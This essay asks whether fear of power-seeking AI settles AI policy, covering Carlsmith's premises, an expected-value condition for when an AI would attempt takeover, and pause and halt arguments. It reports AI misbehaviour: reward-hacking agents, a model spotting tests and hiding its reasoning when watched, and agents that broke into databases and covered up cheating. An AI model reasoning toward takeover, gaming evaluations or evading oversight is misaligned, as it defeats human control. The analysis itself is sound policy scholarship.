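# Does fear of power-seeking AI settle how AI should be governed?

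## What the power-seeking threat model says and which policies are in dispute

An AI system is power-seeking if it gains or keeps resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help it reach its goals. Since the late 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that very capable systems might seek power against human wishes and gain lasting control over humanity, which they call takeover.

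People who fear power-seeking AI recommend very different policies. Some want a worldwide stop to the most advanced development. Others want to slow it down, bring it under one government-led project, or publish AI models for anyone to run, and a few would give AI systems legal rights. It is not obvious whether believing in the danger is enough to commit a person to any of these policies, or whether that also takes beliefs about values, what rivals will do, and what is feasible and legitimate.

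A threat model is an account of how a harm would come about: who or what causes it, by what steps, and how likely it is. Different threat models can end in the same harm. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, describes engineered viruses that a despairing individual, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI agent might release. The individual or cult would be misusing an AI system that does what its user wants, whereas the rogue agent would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The power-seeking threat model covers only misaligned systems, so someone who fears AI mainly because of what terrorists or governments could do with it holds a different threat model.

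### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the debate draws on Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith, a philosopher, first made the report public in April 2021, when he worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they model the world well enough to recognise how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His argument has six premises about the years up to 2070, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

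| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
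| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent. He gave the premise about difficulty only 40 per cent because a system needs to behave well only in the situations it will meet, and because he expected testing to expose many problems before release. He was more pessimistic about what happens once such systems are in use, since developers differ widely in caution and he saw poor prospects for international coordination. He also gave full disempowerment 40 per cent, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of human control everywhere, and governments might respond in between with recalls, bans and treaties.

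The overall probability depends heavily on how hard alignment is. A reader who is sure of the first three premises multiplies only the last three and gets about 25 per cent.

Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. His total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he used low and high guesses for the premises. He also worried that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the total as premises are added. He therefore restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology of companies like Anthropic, the AI developer he was about to join, would destroy humanity's future. This forecast is somewhat broader than the report's,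 which has a date attached and excludes catastrophes that people cause with AI's help.

The six premises contain no policy recommendations. The first five are forecasts, and the sixth is a judgement about how bad an outcome would be. The forecasts do depend partly on predictions about policy, since a reader who trusts governments to react to early accidents will assign lower probabilities to great damage and to disempowerment. Carlsmith closes the report by calling what to do about the risk "a further question", and he later wrote a separate essay about limiting AI capabilities, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He supports "the right kind" of global prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until people understand much better how to do it safely, but he also took a job at a leading AI company.

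### When a system would try to take over

The argument that misaligned systems will tend to seek power rests on instrumental convergence. According to this thesis, some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so very different systems will tend to pursue them. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that manages an electricity grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power to one town and not another. This behaviour is misaligned and may do real harm, but it does not threaten humanity. The system would look more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to get better at planning how to favour that town, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it from the grid.

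An old objection is that most people do not devote their lives to gaining power. Carlsmith replied in 2021 that this reflects their circumstances, since most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few find it worthwhile to start a billion-dollar company.

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) also focuses on the downsides of seeking power, and sets out when a rational system would attempt takeover. The system must be able to plan, stick to its plans and consider takeover among them. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to benefit from takeover. Finally, its incentives must favour attempting takeover over the best plan without it. That depends on how much the system would gain, what it would dislike doing along the way, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how well it would do without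 trying.

If the system weighs all this by expected value, as Carlsmith roughly assumes, the condition on incentives fits on one line. Let *p* be the chance of success, *S* the value to the system of a successful takeover (less whatever it dislikes doing to get there), *F* the value of a failed attempt and *B* the value of the best harmless plan. The attempt is worthwhile when *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than *B*, or, rearranged, when

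*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Carlsmith borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Suppose that making the paperclip peacefully is worth 0.999 to the system, complete certainty is worth 1, and losing the paperclip is worth 0. Takeover is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 99.9 per cent. A system that expects to get very little of what it wants under human control, say 0.1 on the same scale, would attempt takeover at any chance of success above 10 per cent.

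Classic arguments for AI risk leave out this calculation, Carlsmith writes, because they assume systems so capable that they could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such a system could disregard the consequences of failure, and if it had been trained to be averse to lying or killing, it could look for a way to take over that the aversion doesn't cover. The risk of failure and the trained aversions both matter again if takeover might well fail, or if the only way to do it involves hacking data centres and deceiving people. Even fairly crude training against deception might then be enough. If systems that powerful do arrive, Carlsmith still finds the situation "extremely scary".

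A commenter under the essay went further and argued that even an easy takeover might not be worth the trouble, because a system could get rich lawfully by selling its labour and avoid a damaging fight with people and other AI systems. Another commenter replied that takeover need not involve a fight, because AI systems might spread an ideology that leads people to submit to them, or find legal ways to do ruinous things.

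### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the thesis of instrumental convergence in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates claims that other writers tend to conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that such agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that these agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

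One could object that misaligned systems will lack such scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a system that slightly overvalues people's drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The known laboratory failures are small. One agent, rewarded when it could see no dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began hoarding the keys. Thorstad doubts that such errors will grow into indifference to humanity's fate in systems trained on vast amounts of human writing. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

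That last piece of evidence is weak, because a chatbot's answer to a question is a poor guide to what an autonomous system will do over a long task. Carlsmith had also pointed out that a program built to lose at chess would not start trying to win once it learned what people mean by "good".

Thorstad's objections to the mathematical arguments are stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping more options open tends to be the best move. They considered every way of reassigning the rewards among the possible states, and showed that a move that leaves more options is best in at least as many cases as one that leaves fewer. Shutdown leaves none, so they inferred that agents would generally resist it. Thorstad objects that nobody trains an AI system by shuffling rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob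 her, and although swapping the rewards would reverse his preference, that does not make him likely to rob her. He also replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, and the same theorem then implies that most agents would enter the network and stay there.

The best published reply is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events, and asks what it would choose if its goals were drawn at random. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes. Under three of his four definitions, the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one, and under the other it is at least as likely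 to do so. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power will always predict the agent's choice. An agent that is easy to please wants protection against a few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance at a few good ones, and these are different kinds of power.

The limit matters much less when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world of many rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power. His formal analysis reaches the same condition that Carlsmith gave in 2024. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be ample reason to worry.

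Part of the objection still stands. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems' goals will resemble random ones, and he allows that training might reliably produce systems with no inclination to seek power. How well training shapes goals is an empirical question that theorems about average agents cannot settle. Other defenders put less weight on the thesis. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, replying to critics of their own work on AI risk, give it as one of three reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. The other two are that AI systems may form goals that conflict with human ones and that alignment techniques have an uninspiring record. The gap Thorstad has found in the leading arguments is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, but not to put it at zero.

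The tests and incidents of 2026 are evidence of how well training works. Models have got around limits their developers set, which makes it harder to dismiss misalignment in working systems as hypothetical, though this falls far short of trying to gain lasting power over people. In *Pacing consensus* (2026), Robin Sloan quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

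### The policies in dispute

Many of the proposals concern speed, and people use the words loosely. AI Impacts, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, included under "slowing down" a general drop in the rate of progress, a shift of effort away from the riskiest work, and a stop to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. The main positions are these:

- A halt is an indefinite, international stop to building more capable frontier systems, meaning systems beyond the most advanced that exist.
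- A pause is a temporary stop to frontier development.
- Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities improve while development continues.
- A single project would gather frontier development into one effort under the leadership of a state.
- Open release means publishing a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter it.
- Resilience means strengthening society so that it can absorb and recover from harm, whoever has the technology.
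- Rights for AI systems would give them legal protections, such as a right to keep what they earn, partly so that they have less reason to take what they want by force.

Carlsmith's condition for a takeover attempt helps explain why people propose so many remedies in response to one threat model. A halt, a pause or pacing would delay the point at which some system is almost certain to succeed. Resilience would lower a system's chance of success, and giving AI systems rights would raise the value of the harmless alternative. Supporters of a single project and supporters of open release disagree about whether a takeover is less likely when few people control advanced AI or when many do.

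One policy can also address several fears. In July 2026 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen called for an international deal that would spread the arrival of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they hoped a slower timeline would lessen the loss of control over AI, mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and governments' lack of time to prepare. Someone could therefore support their plan while rejecting Carlsmith's argument entirely.

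For each policy, we have to test whether someone who accepts the power-seeking threat model must also accept the policy. They can refuse it without contradiction if the case for it needs a premise that the threat model does not contain.

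## What must be added to an estimate of risk before a policy follows

People who say that the danger of AI takeover "supports" a policy may mean any of four things:

- Entailment: it would be a contradiction to accept the threat model and reject the policy.
- Entailment with added premises: the policy follows for anyone who also accepts certain other claims, which the argument states openly.
- Expected value: the policy is worth more if the threat model is true than if it is false, although it may still cost too much or do less good than another policy.
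- Association: people who accept the threat model tend to favour the policy, for whatever reason.

Association is the easiest to observe, but it shows little about anyone's reasons. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, the columnist Schlott describes a conversation she moderated between Oren Etzioni, an AI entrepreneur and optimist, and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who fears catastrophe. They disagreed about the danger, yet both wanted governments to regulate AI. Etzioni was also "terrified" of what democratic politics would produce when fear drove the regulation of something people do not understand.

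People also react very differently to the same number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of AI doom at 15 per cent and called herself an optimist because it was so low. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who describe this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, thought the figure would have to be about a thousand times lower to count as optimistic.

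### The missing premises

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that writers on morality slip from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, and asked them to explain how the second could follow from the first. By that standard, no policy follows from Carlsmith's forecasts alone. Adding his judgement that disempowerment would be a catastrophe is not enough either, because someone can agree with it and still not know what to do.

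Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is fairly easy to close in this case. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) moves from "likely to cause human extinction" to the need for "a rapid policy response" by relying on a premise few would reject, that governments should try to prevent extinction. Justifying a particular response is much harder.

The philosopher Douglas Walton gave the simplest form of a practical argument: I have a goal, this action is a means to it, so I ought to do it. He added questions that a critic should ask, including whether the action is possible, whether some other means would serve the goal better, whether the action conflicts with other goals, and what side effects it would have. A bad answer can defeat the conclusion even when the goal is good. Isabela Fairclough and Norman Fairclough developed a similar scheme for political speech in *Political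 Discourse Analysis* (2012). In their scheme, a speaker argues for an action from the circumstances, a goal, the values behind the goal, and a claim that the action will achieve it, but the threat model describes only the circumstances.

To get from an estimate of risk to an AI policy, we need five more premises: what counts as a loss, whether the measure works, whether rivals comply with it, what drawbacks it has, and whether it is legitimate.

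Thorstad lists philosophical grounds for denying even that human extinction would be a catastrophe. Some philosophers hold that adding happy people to the world does not make it better. Others expect our descendants to suffer, or think that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous. Few people who write about AI policy hold these views, and a more common disagreement is about which other losses should count. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises a 2025 RAND Corporation study that set nuclear war aside because the usable warheads could not kill everyone, though they could kill hundreds of millions. Someone who gives such a war nearly as much weight as extinction will care more about how people misuse AI, and may rank policies differently.

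Whether a measure works depends on technical facts that the threat model does not establish. A law requiring safety tests before release, for example, is useful only if the tests can distinguish a safe system from one that behaves well because it recognises the test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Someone who fears power-seeking could reasonably conclude that mandatory testing is too weak to rely on.

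80,000 Hours also explains how competition discourages companies from pausing. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. But every week a company waits, competitors can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them believe a general slowdown would be safer. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

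Estimates of the losses from restricting AI vary just as much. Will Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, argues that people who urge caution often overlook the time value of innovation, meaning the productivity and quality of life that a society goes without when it delays a useful technology. The losses also fall unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether governments could persuade the people and firms who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

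Their question is partly about legitimacy, because they hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. David Krueger, a safety researcher, wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and suggests ending the production of advanced AI chips. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* objects that enforcing such limits would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. Rinehart points out that regulation might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. In about a dozen meetings with people worried about AI, he met only one who knew this. He expected the courts to strike down SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024, so no court ruled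 on it.

Concerns about legitimacy can also support restricting AI. A company that builds a system that might escape control exposes everyone else to a risk they never accepted, and a liberal might object to that as strongly as to a ban.

### Why agreement on the facts may not end a dispute

Better science may not supply most of what policymakers need beyond an estimate of risk. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that research often deepens a dispute, because nature is so complicated that each side can find sound facts that suit its values, and because scientists in different disciplines have different ideas of what is worth measuring. In disputes over genetically modified crops, a molecular biologist is likely to look at the altered plant and an ecologist at the fields around it, so they may judge the risk differently.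 Sarewitz concluded that people have to argue out their conflicting values through politics before science can help them much.

The Hugging Face incident of 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models, can be read in two ways. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. Breakthrough Journal attributes this to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, impossible tasks, a poorly secured test environment, and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off. People who worry about misalignment can accept all of this and still see the incident as a warning, because training had produced behaviour that nobody wanted. The first reading suggests better engineering and containment, while the second gives more reason to slow development.

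The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks information can settle some disputes. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he imagines people in a building as a tornado approaches. They all want to survive, so knowing the tornado's path is enough to settle what they should do. He contrasts this with a debate on abortion, which no amount of medical information would settle because the participants want different things. Pielke warns against experts who present their preferred policy as if it followed from the science alone. He wants more of them to act as "honest brokers" who set out the range of choices and leave the decision to others.

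An AI takeover looks much more like Pielke's tornado than like abortion, since hardly anyone wants it. But the tornado example works partly because everyone knows the building's basement is safe, and they give up nothing by going there. People who fear an AI takeover and want to survive still disagree about which policies would keep them safe.

### A pause worked through

A small calculation shows how much depends on the added premises. Let *p* be the risk of takeover if development goes on, *q* the risk under a pause that rivals respect, and *s* the risk under a pause that rivals break. The chance that they comply is *c*. Let *L* be the loss from takeover and *d* the cost of delay, measured in the same units. The risk under a pause is then *cq* + (1 − *c*)*s*, and pausing is the better choice when

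(*p* − [*cq* + (1 − *c*)*s*])*L* > *d*.

The left side is the expected loss that the pause avoids. In an invented example, the risk is 20 per cent without a pause, 10 per cent if rivals respect it and 25 per cent if they break it, with *L* at 100 and *d* at 3. The risk is highest if rivals break the pause, because the more careful developers have stopped and the less careful ones have taken the lead.

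If rivals are 80 per cent likely to comply, the risk under a pause is 13 per cent. The pause avoids an expected loss of 7 and the delay causes a loss of 3, so pausing is worthwhile. If rivals are only 20 per cent likely to comply, the risk under a pause is 22 per cent, and pausing does harm even before counting the loss from delay. The pause breaks even if rivals are about 53 per cent likely to comply.

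| Chance that rivals comply | What else changes | Expected loss avoided | After the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | nothing | 7 | +4 |
| 20% | nothing | −2 | −5 |
| 80% | a respected pause lowers the risk only to 18% | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| 80% | delay costs 10 | 7 | −3 |
| 20% | all three risks double | −4 | −7 |

The risk of takeover from uncontrolled development is 20 per cent in each of the first four rows, but only the first row favours a pause. A supporter and an opponent of a pause could share the same threat model and disagree only about how China or a rival company would behave.

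The last row is more surprising, because someone twice as frightened as the others has even more reason to oppose the pause. A broken pause would make a larger danger worse. With compliance at 80 per cent, the same doubling would raise the net benefit from 4 to 11. So the threat model raises the expected value of a pause only if the pause would reduce the danger.

The calculation compares a pause only with carrying on as before, although pacing or resilience might be better than either. It treats compliance as all or nothing, although rivals might cheat a little and inspections could make them more likely to comply. It also leaves out legitimacy. One could count illegitimacy as one of a policy's harms, but many people think that governments may not do certain things even when the expected benefits outweigh the harms.

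### Whether extinction outweighs everything else

People who think policy follows closely from fear of AI takeover can reply that these numbers greatly understate the harm of extinction. If takeover would end humanity's future, the loss would be thousands or millions of times greater than the loss from a few years' delay, and lost growth would hardly matter.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it. She expects that badly designed rules will mostly slow development by accident, which she counts as mild over-regulation. She also thinks there is little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to start again for an extremely long time. She compares this worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out, in case one can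 never get warm again.

Her argument is strong against one kind of opponent, someone who agrees that a measure would reduce the risk of extinction but thinks it would cost too much. Suppose a broken pause is no worse than no pause, so that *s* is also 20 per cent. If rivals are only 20 per cent likely to comply, the pause avoids an expected loss of 2, which is less than its cost of 3. If extinction is ten times as bad, the pause avoids an expected loss of 20, and it is worthwhile as long as rivals have even a 3 per cent chance of complying.

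If a broken pause instead raises the risk to 25 per cent, the break-even chance of compliance is 53 per cent. Treating extinction as ten times worse lowers it to 35 per cent, but no loss, however large, lowers it below one third. When the chance of compliance is less than one third, the pause increases the chance of extinction, so the case against pausing gets stronger the worse extinction is.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* collects very short stories about how this might happen. Its author strongly expects more than one of the dynamics they describe to occur if heavy regulation passes, but does not expect every story to come true, and some exclude one another. These expectations bear on Grace's claim that bad rules mostly slow development, though they do not prove that regulation would backfire. A rule that slows everyone adds to the harm from delay, which Grace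 can fairly call small, but a rule that gives reckless developers the lead adds to the risk of takeover itself.

The argument also depends on how bad it would be to stop for good. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the groups most worried about extinction, largely shares Grace's view of the balance. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* quotes him as saying that the risk of overshooting is real but far smaller than the risk of undershooting. It also quotes his earlier statement that MIRI's leaders think never building artificial general intelligence would be "the worst catastrophe in history", because nearly all of the future's value would be lost.

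On that view, a pause that never ended would be a loss on the same scale as takeover. In the favourable version of the example, with compliance at 80 per cent, a chance of about 4 per cent that the pause becomes permanent would cancel its net benefit. The asymmetry then depends on Grace's second claim, that people would start again. She is probably right that they would not forget about such a useful technology. It is less clear that they would be free to resume, since a body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide stop might also be powerful enough to prolong it.

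Some definitions of existential risk, including the one Rinehart uses, cover permanent global totalitarianism as well as extinction. If enforcing a halt made lasting tyranny even slightly more likely, opponents of the halt could argue from enormous stakes, just as its supporters do.

Grace's argument therefore justifies a measure, even at very large economic cost, when the measure clearly lowers the total risk of irreversible disaster and its drawbacks are much less severe than such a disaster. But the argument doesn't establish which measure to choose. Someone convinced that preventing extinction matters most should choose whatever policy makes extinction least likely, and supporters of a halt, a single project and open release each claim that theirs does.

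Letting the stakes grow without limit creates a further difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction is bad enough, the smallest difference in risk between two policies outweighs all their ordinary drawbacks, and the choice depends on differences too small for anyone to estimate.

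### Whether policy needs a reliable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI at all. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that each fails for this risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as insurers do with drivers. But human extinction through AI has no close precedent, and the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are weak evidence about the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. Another way is to rely on a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. There are no comparable observations or theory for technological progress and the way governments respond to it.

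That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting ordinary events, was 0.38 per cent, and three quarters of them gave 1 per cent or less.

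A good forecasting record does not show whose estimates of very rare events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they predict, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet showing reliably that the other was better would take on the order of a hundred million predictions under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk tend to be too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts.

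This is a good case against treating any single figure as a measurement, but a weaker one against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on development are likely to increase existential risk, and a commenter under their essay asked how they could know that if such risks are so hard to estimate. We have no past cases from which to estimate how a restriction would affect an unprecedented event. They had already answered part of this objection by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, but that principle concerns legitimacy and does not make their own forecast more reliable.

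Another commenter pointed out that policy requires an estimate of what a measure would change. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and everyone was sure that engineers would divert it, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but cancelling the diversion would still be a disaster. A forecast of doom that already includes people's likely response also does not show how much that response changes the risk. In the pause example, a government needs *q*, *s* and *c* as well as *p*, but the well-known surveys and tournaments mostly estimate *p*.

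Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on those who warn of the danger. He points to the British government's 2023 summit, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute to work on existential risk from AI, and SB 1047, and argues that this much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. He thinks the case from power-seeking has yet to provide one. His demand is reasonable for a worldwide halt, which would be costly and hard to reverse, but less convincing for research or a summit, because a government can sensibly spend a little on a danger it thinks improbable. How strong the argument has to be depends on what the measure costs and what happens if the sceptics are wrong.

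Advocates of precaution would place the burden elsewhere, since they would not accept unreliable estimates as a reason to wait. The best-known version of their principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development. Under that version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

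Rinehart traces the economic case for precaution to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They showed that even a society with no special dislike of risk should favour choices that keep its options open, because it may know more later. According to Rinehart, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added in 1994 that putting off a decision also has drawbacks. Rinehart would rather society became more tolerant of risk and pressed ahead.

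Arrow and Fisher's reasoning fits AI well if a pause is easy to lift and takeover is permanent. But precaution requires some of the same premises as before. The Rio wording covers only "cost-effective" measures, so someone must first judge what a measure would achieve and cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance when every option carries risks. A government that fears both takeover and a broken pause therefore cannot identify the cautious option from the principle alone.

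However, a government can often decide without an exact probability. In the example where rivals are 80 per cent likely to comply, if all three risks shrink in proportion, the pause remains worthwhile until *p* falls to about 8.6 per cent. The government therefore needs to know only whether the risk is above or below that level. Forecasters may still disagree about which it is. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more for extinction by 2100, and half gave 3 per cent or less. If rivals are only 20 per cent likely to comply, the pause is not worthwhile at any value of *p*, so a better estimate of the danger would not change the decision. The government would do better to find out whether inspections could make rivals comply.

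Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The first half of that advice is sound, and people with very different fears could follow it. Requiring policies to help even if the risk is negligible is much more restrictive, because it rules out any measure with drawbacks whose only benefit is to reduce the risk of takeover, however large that risk is. A similar rule would stop a household from buying fire insurance. The commenter who asked about uncertainty suggested also checking that the chosen policies would help on balance if the risk were high, which is a fairer test.

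## The case for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI come closer than almost anyone else to deriving a policy from the threat model alone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, so governments must stop anyone from building one. Their argument has four main premises:

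1. A superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone (part of the threat model).
2. This is true whoever builds it (part of the threat model).
3. If development continues, someone will build one before anyone finds a safe method (partly in the threat model).
4. Governments can enforce a worldwide halt (outside the threat model).

The prediction that everyone would die starts from how developers make AI systems. They adjust billions of numbers until a system performs well in training, rather than writing goals into it, and they cannot yet check what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who liked sugary, energy-rich food, but their descendants now make sweeteners without calories. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart systems with similarly odd drives would rearrange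 the world for their own purposes, and "we die as a side effect".

Thorstad's objection applies here, since a strange goal is not enough to make a system pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Carlsmith found that the classic arguments assume a system so capable that it could take over easily, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same assumption. Their near-certainty is much harder to defend for systems that are only somewhat more capable than people.

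If it makes no difference who builds the system, the usual reason to race disappears. A British legislator announcing a bill against superintelligence argued in PoliticsHome that such a system would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, so it would not be a weapon for a country to wield. Supporters of a single national project have to deny this, and they expect a sufficiently careful developer to stay in control.

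Policy partly determines whether a safe method arrives in time, because governments can affect how much time there is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the necessary research may take decades, while dangerous systems could arrive in the 2020s. People outside MIRI share some of their doubts. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. That is a good reason to worry, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that no safe method will arrive.

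The case for a halt depends on governments being able to enforce one, which can't be inferred from the motives of AI systems. Someone could be as sure of disaster as Yudkowsky and still think a campaign for a halt was hopeless. The argument also assumes that decades without superintelligence are better than a tiny chance of a friendly one, a value judgement that hardly anyone who expected to die without a halt would reject. If a halt is feasible and governments may legitimately enforce it, anyone who accepts the rest of the argument has to support one.

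### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher, who wrote for MIRI's Technical Governance Team and not for the institute as a whole, compared a halt with three alternatives:

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere. They later use these to stop frontier development until researchers have good grounds to think it safe.
- In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
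- In Light-Touch, private companies carry on with little government intervention, much as they did in 2025.
- In Threat of Sabotage, great powers hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage any that look dangerous.

They rated each scenario for four harms. Bad lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
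|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Only the ratings for loss of control concern misaligned systems. Someone who cared only about that risk would still choose the halt, but would prefer mutual sabotage to the other two alternatives. Barnett and Scher call all three alternatives reckless, and the high risk of war helps explain why they include sabotage. They reject Light-Touch partly because they doubt that investing heavily in defensive technology would be enough, since they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

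On these ratings, the halt does at least as well as every alternative on all four harms, so a reader can choose it without deciding whether war is worse than tyranny. The argument therefore depends little on the reader's values and heavily on the ratings. Barnett and Scher explain that the ratings follow mainly from the general description of each scenario. They describe the halt as a world that has managed to stop dangerous development, so the risk of losing control is low. They list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but the ratings leave out what would happen if countries attempted a halt and failed. By contrast, Barnett and Scher count the national project's likely failures against it, including misaligned systems and a lost lead.

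This gap matters less for what Barnett and Scher want governments to do first. They see too little political will for a halt, so they mainly ask for the off switch, which governments could build without committing to use it. They argue that the same monitoring and emergency powers would help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is improbable could therefore support building the switch, unless they were more afraid of whoever controlled it.

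### What the treaty would require

Proposals for a halt had few detailed terms until recently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of a moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A longer draft from MIRI's governance team, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China.

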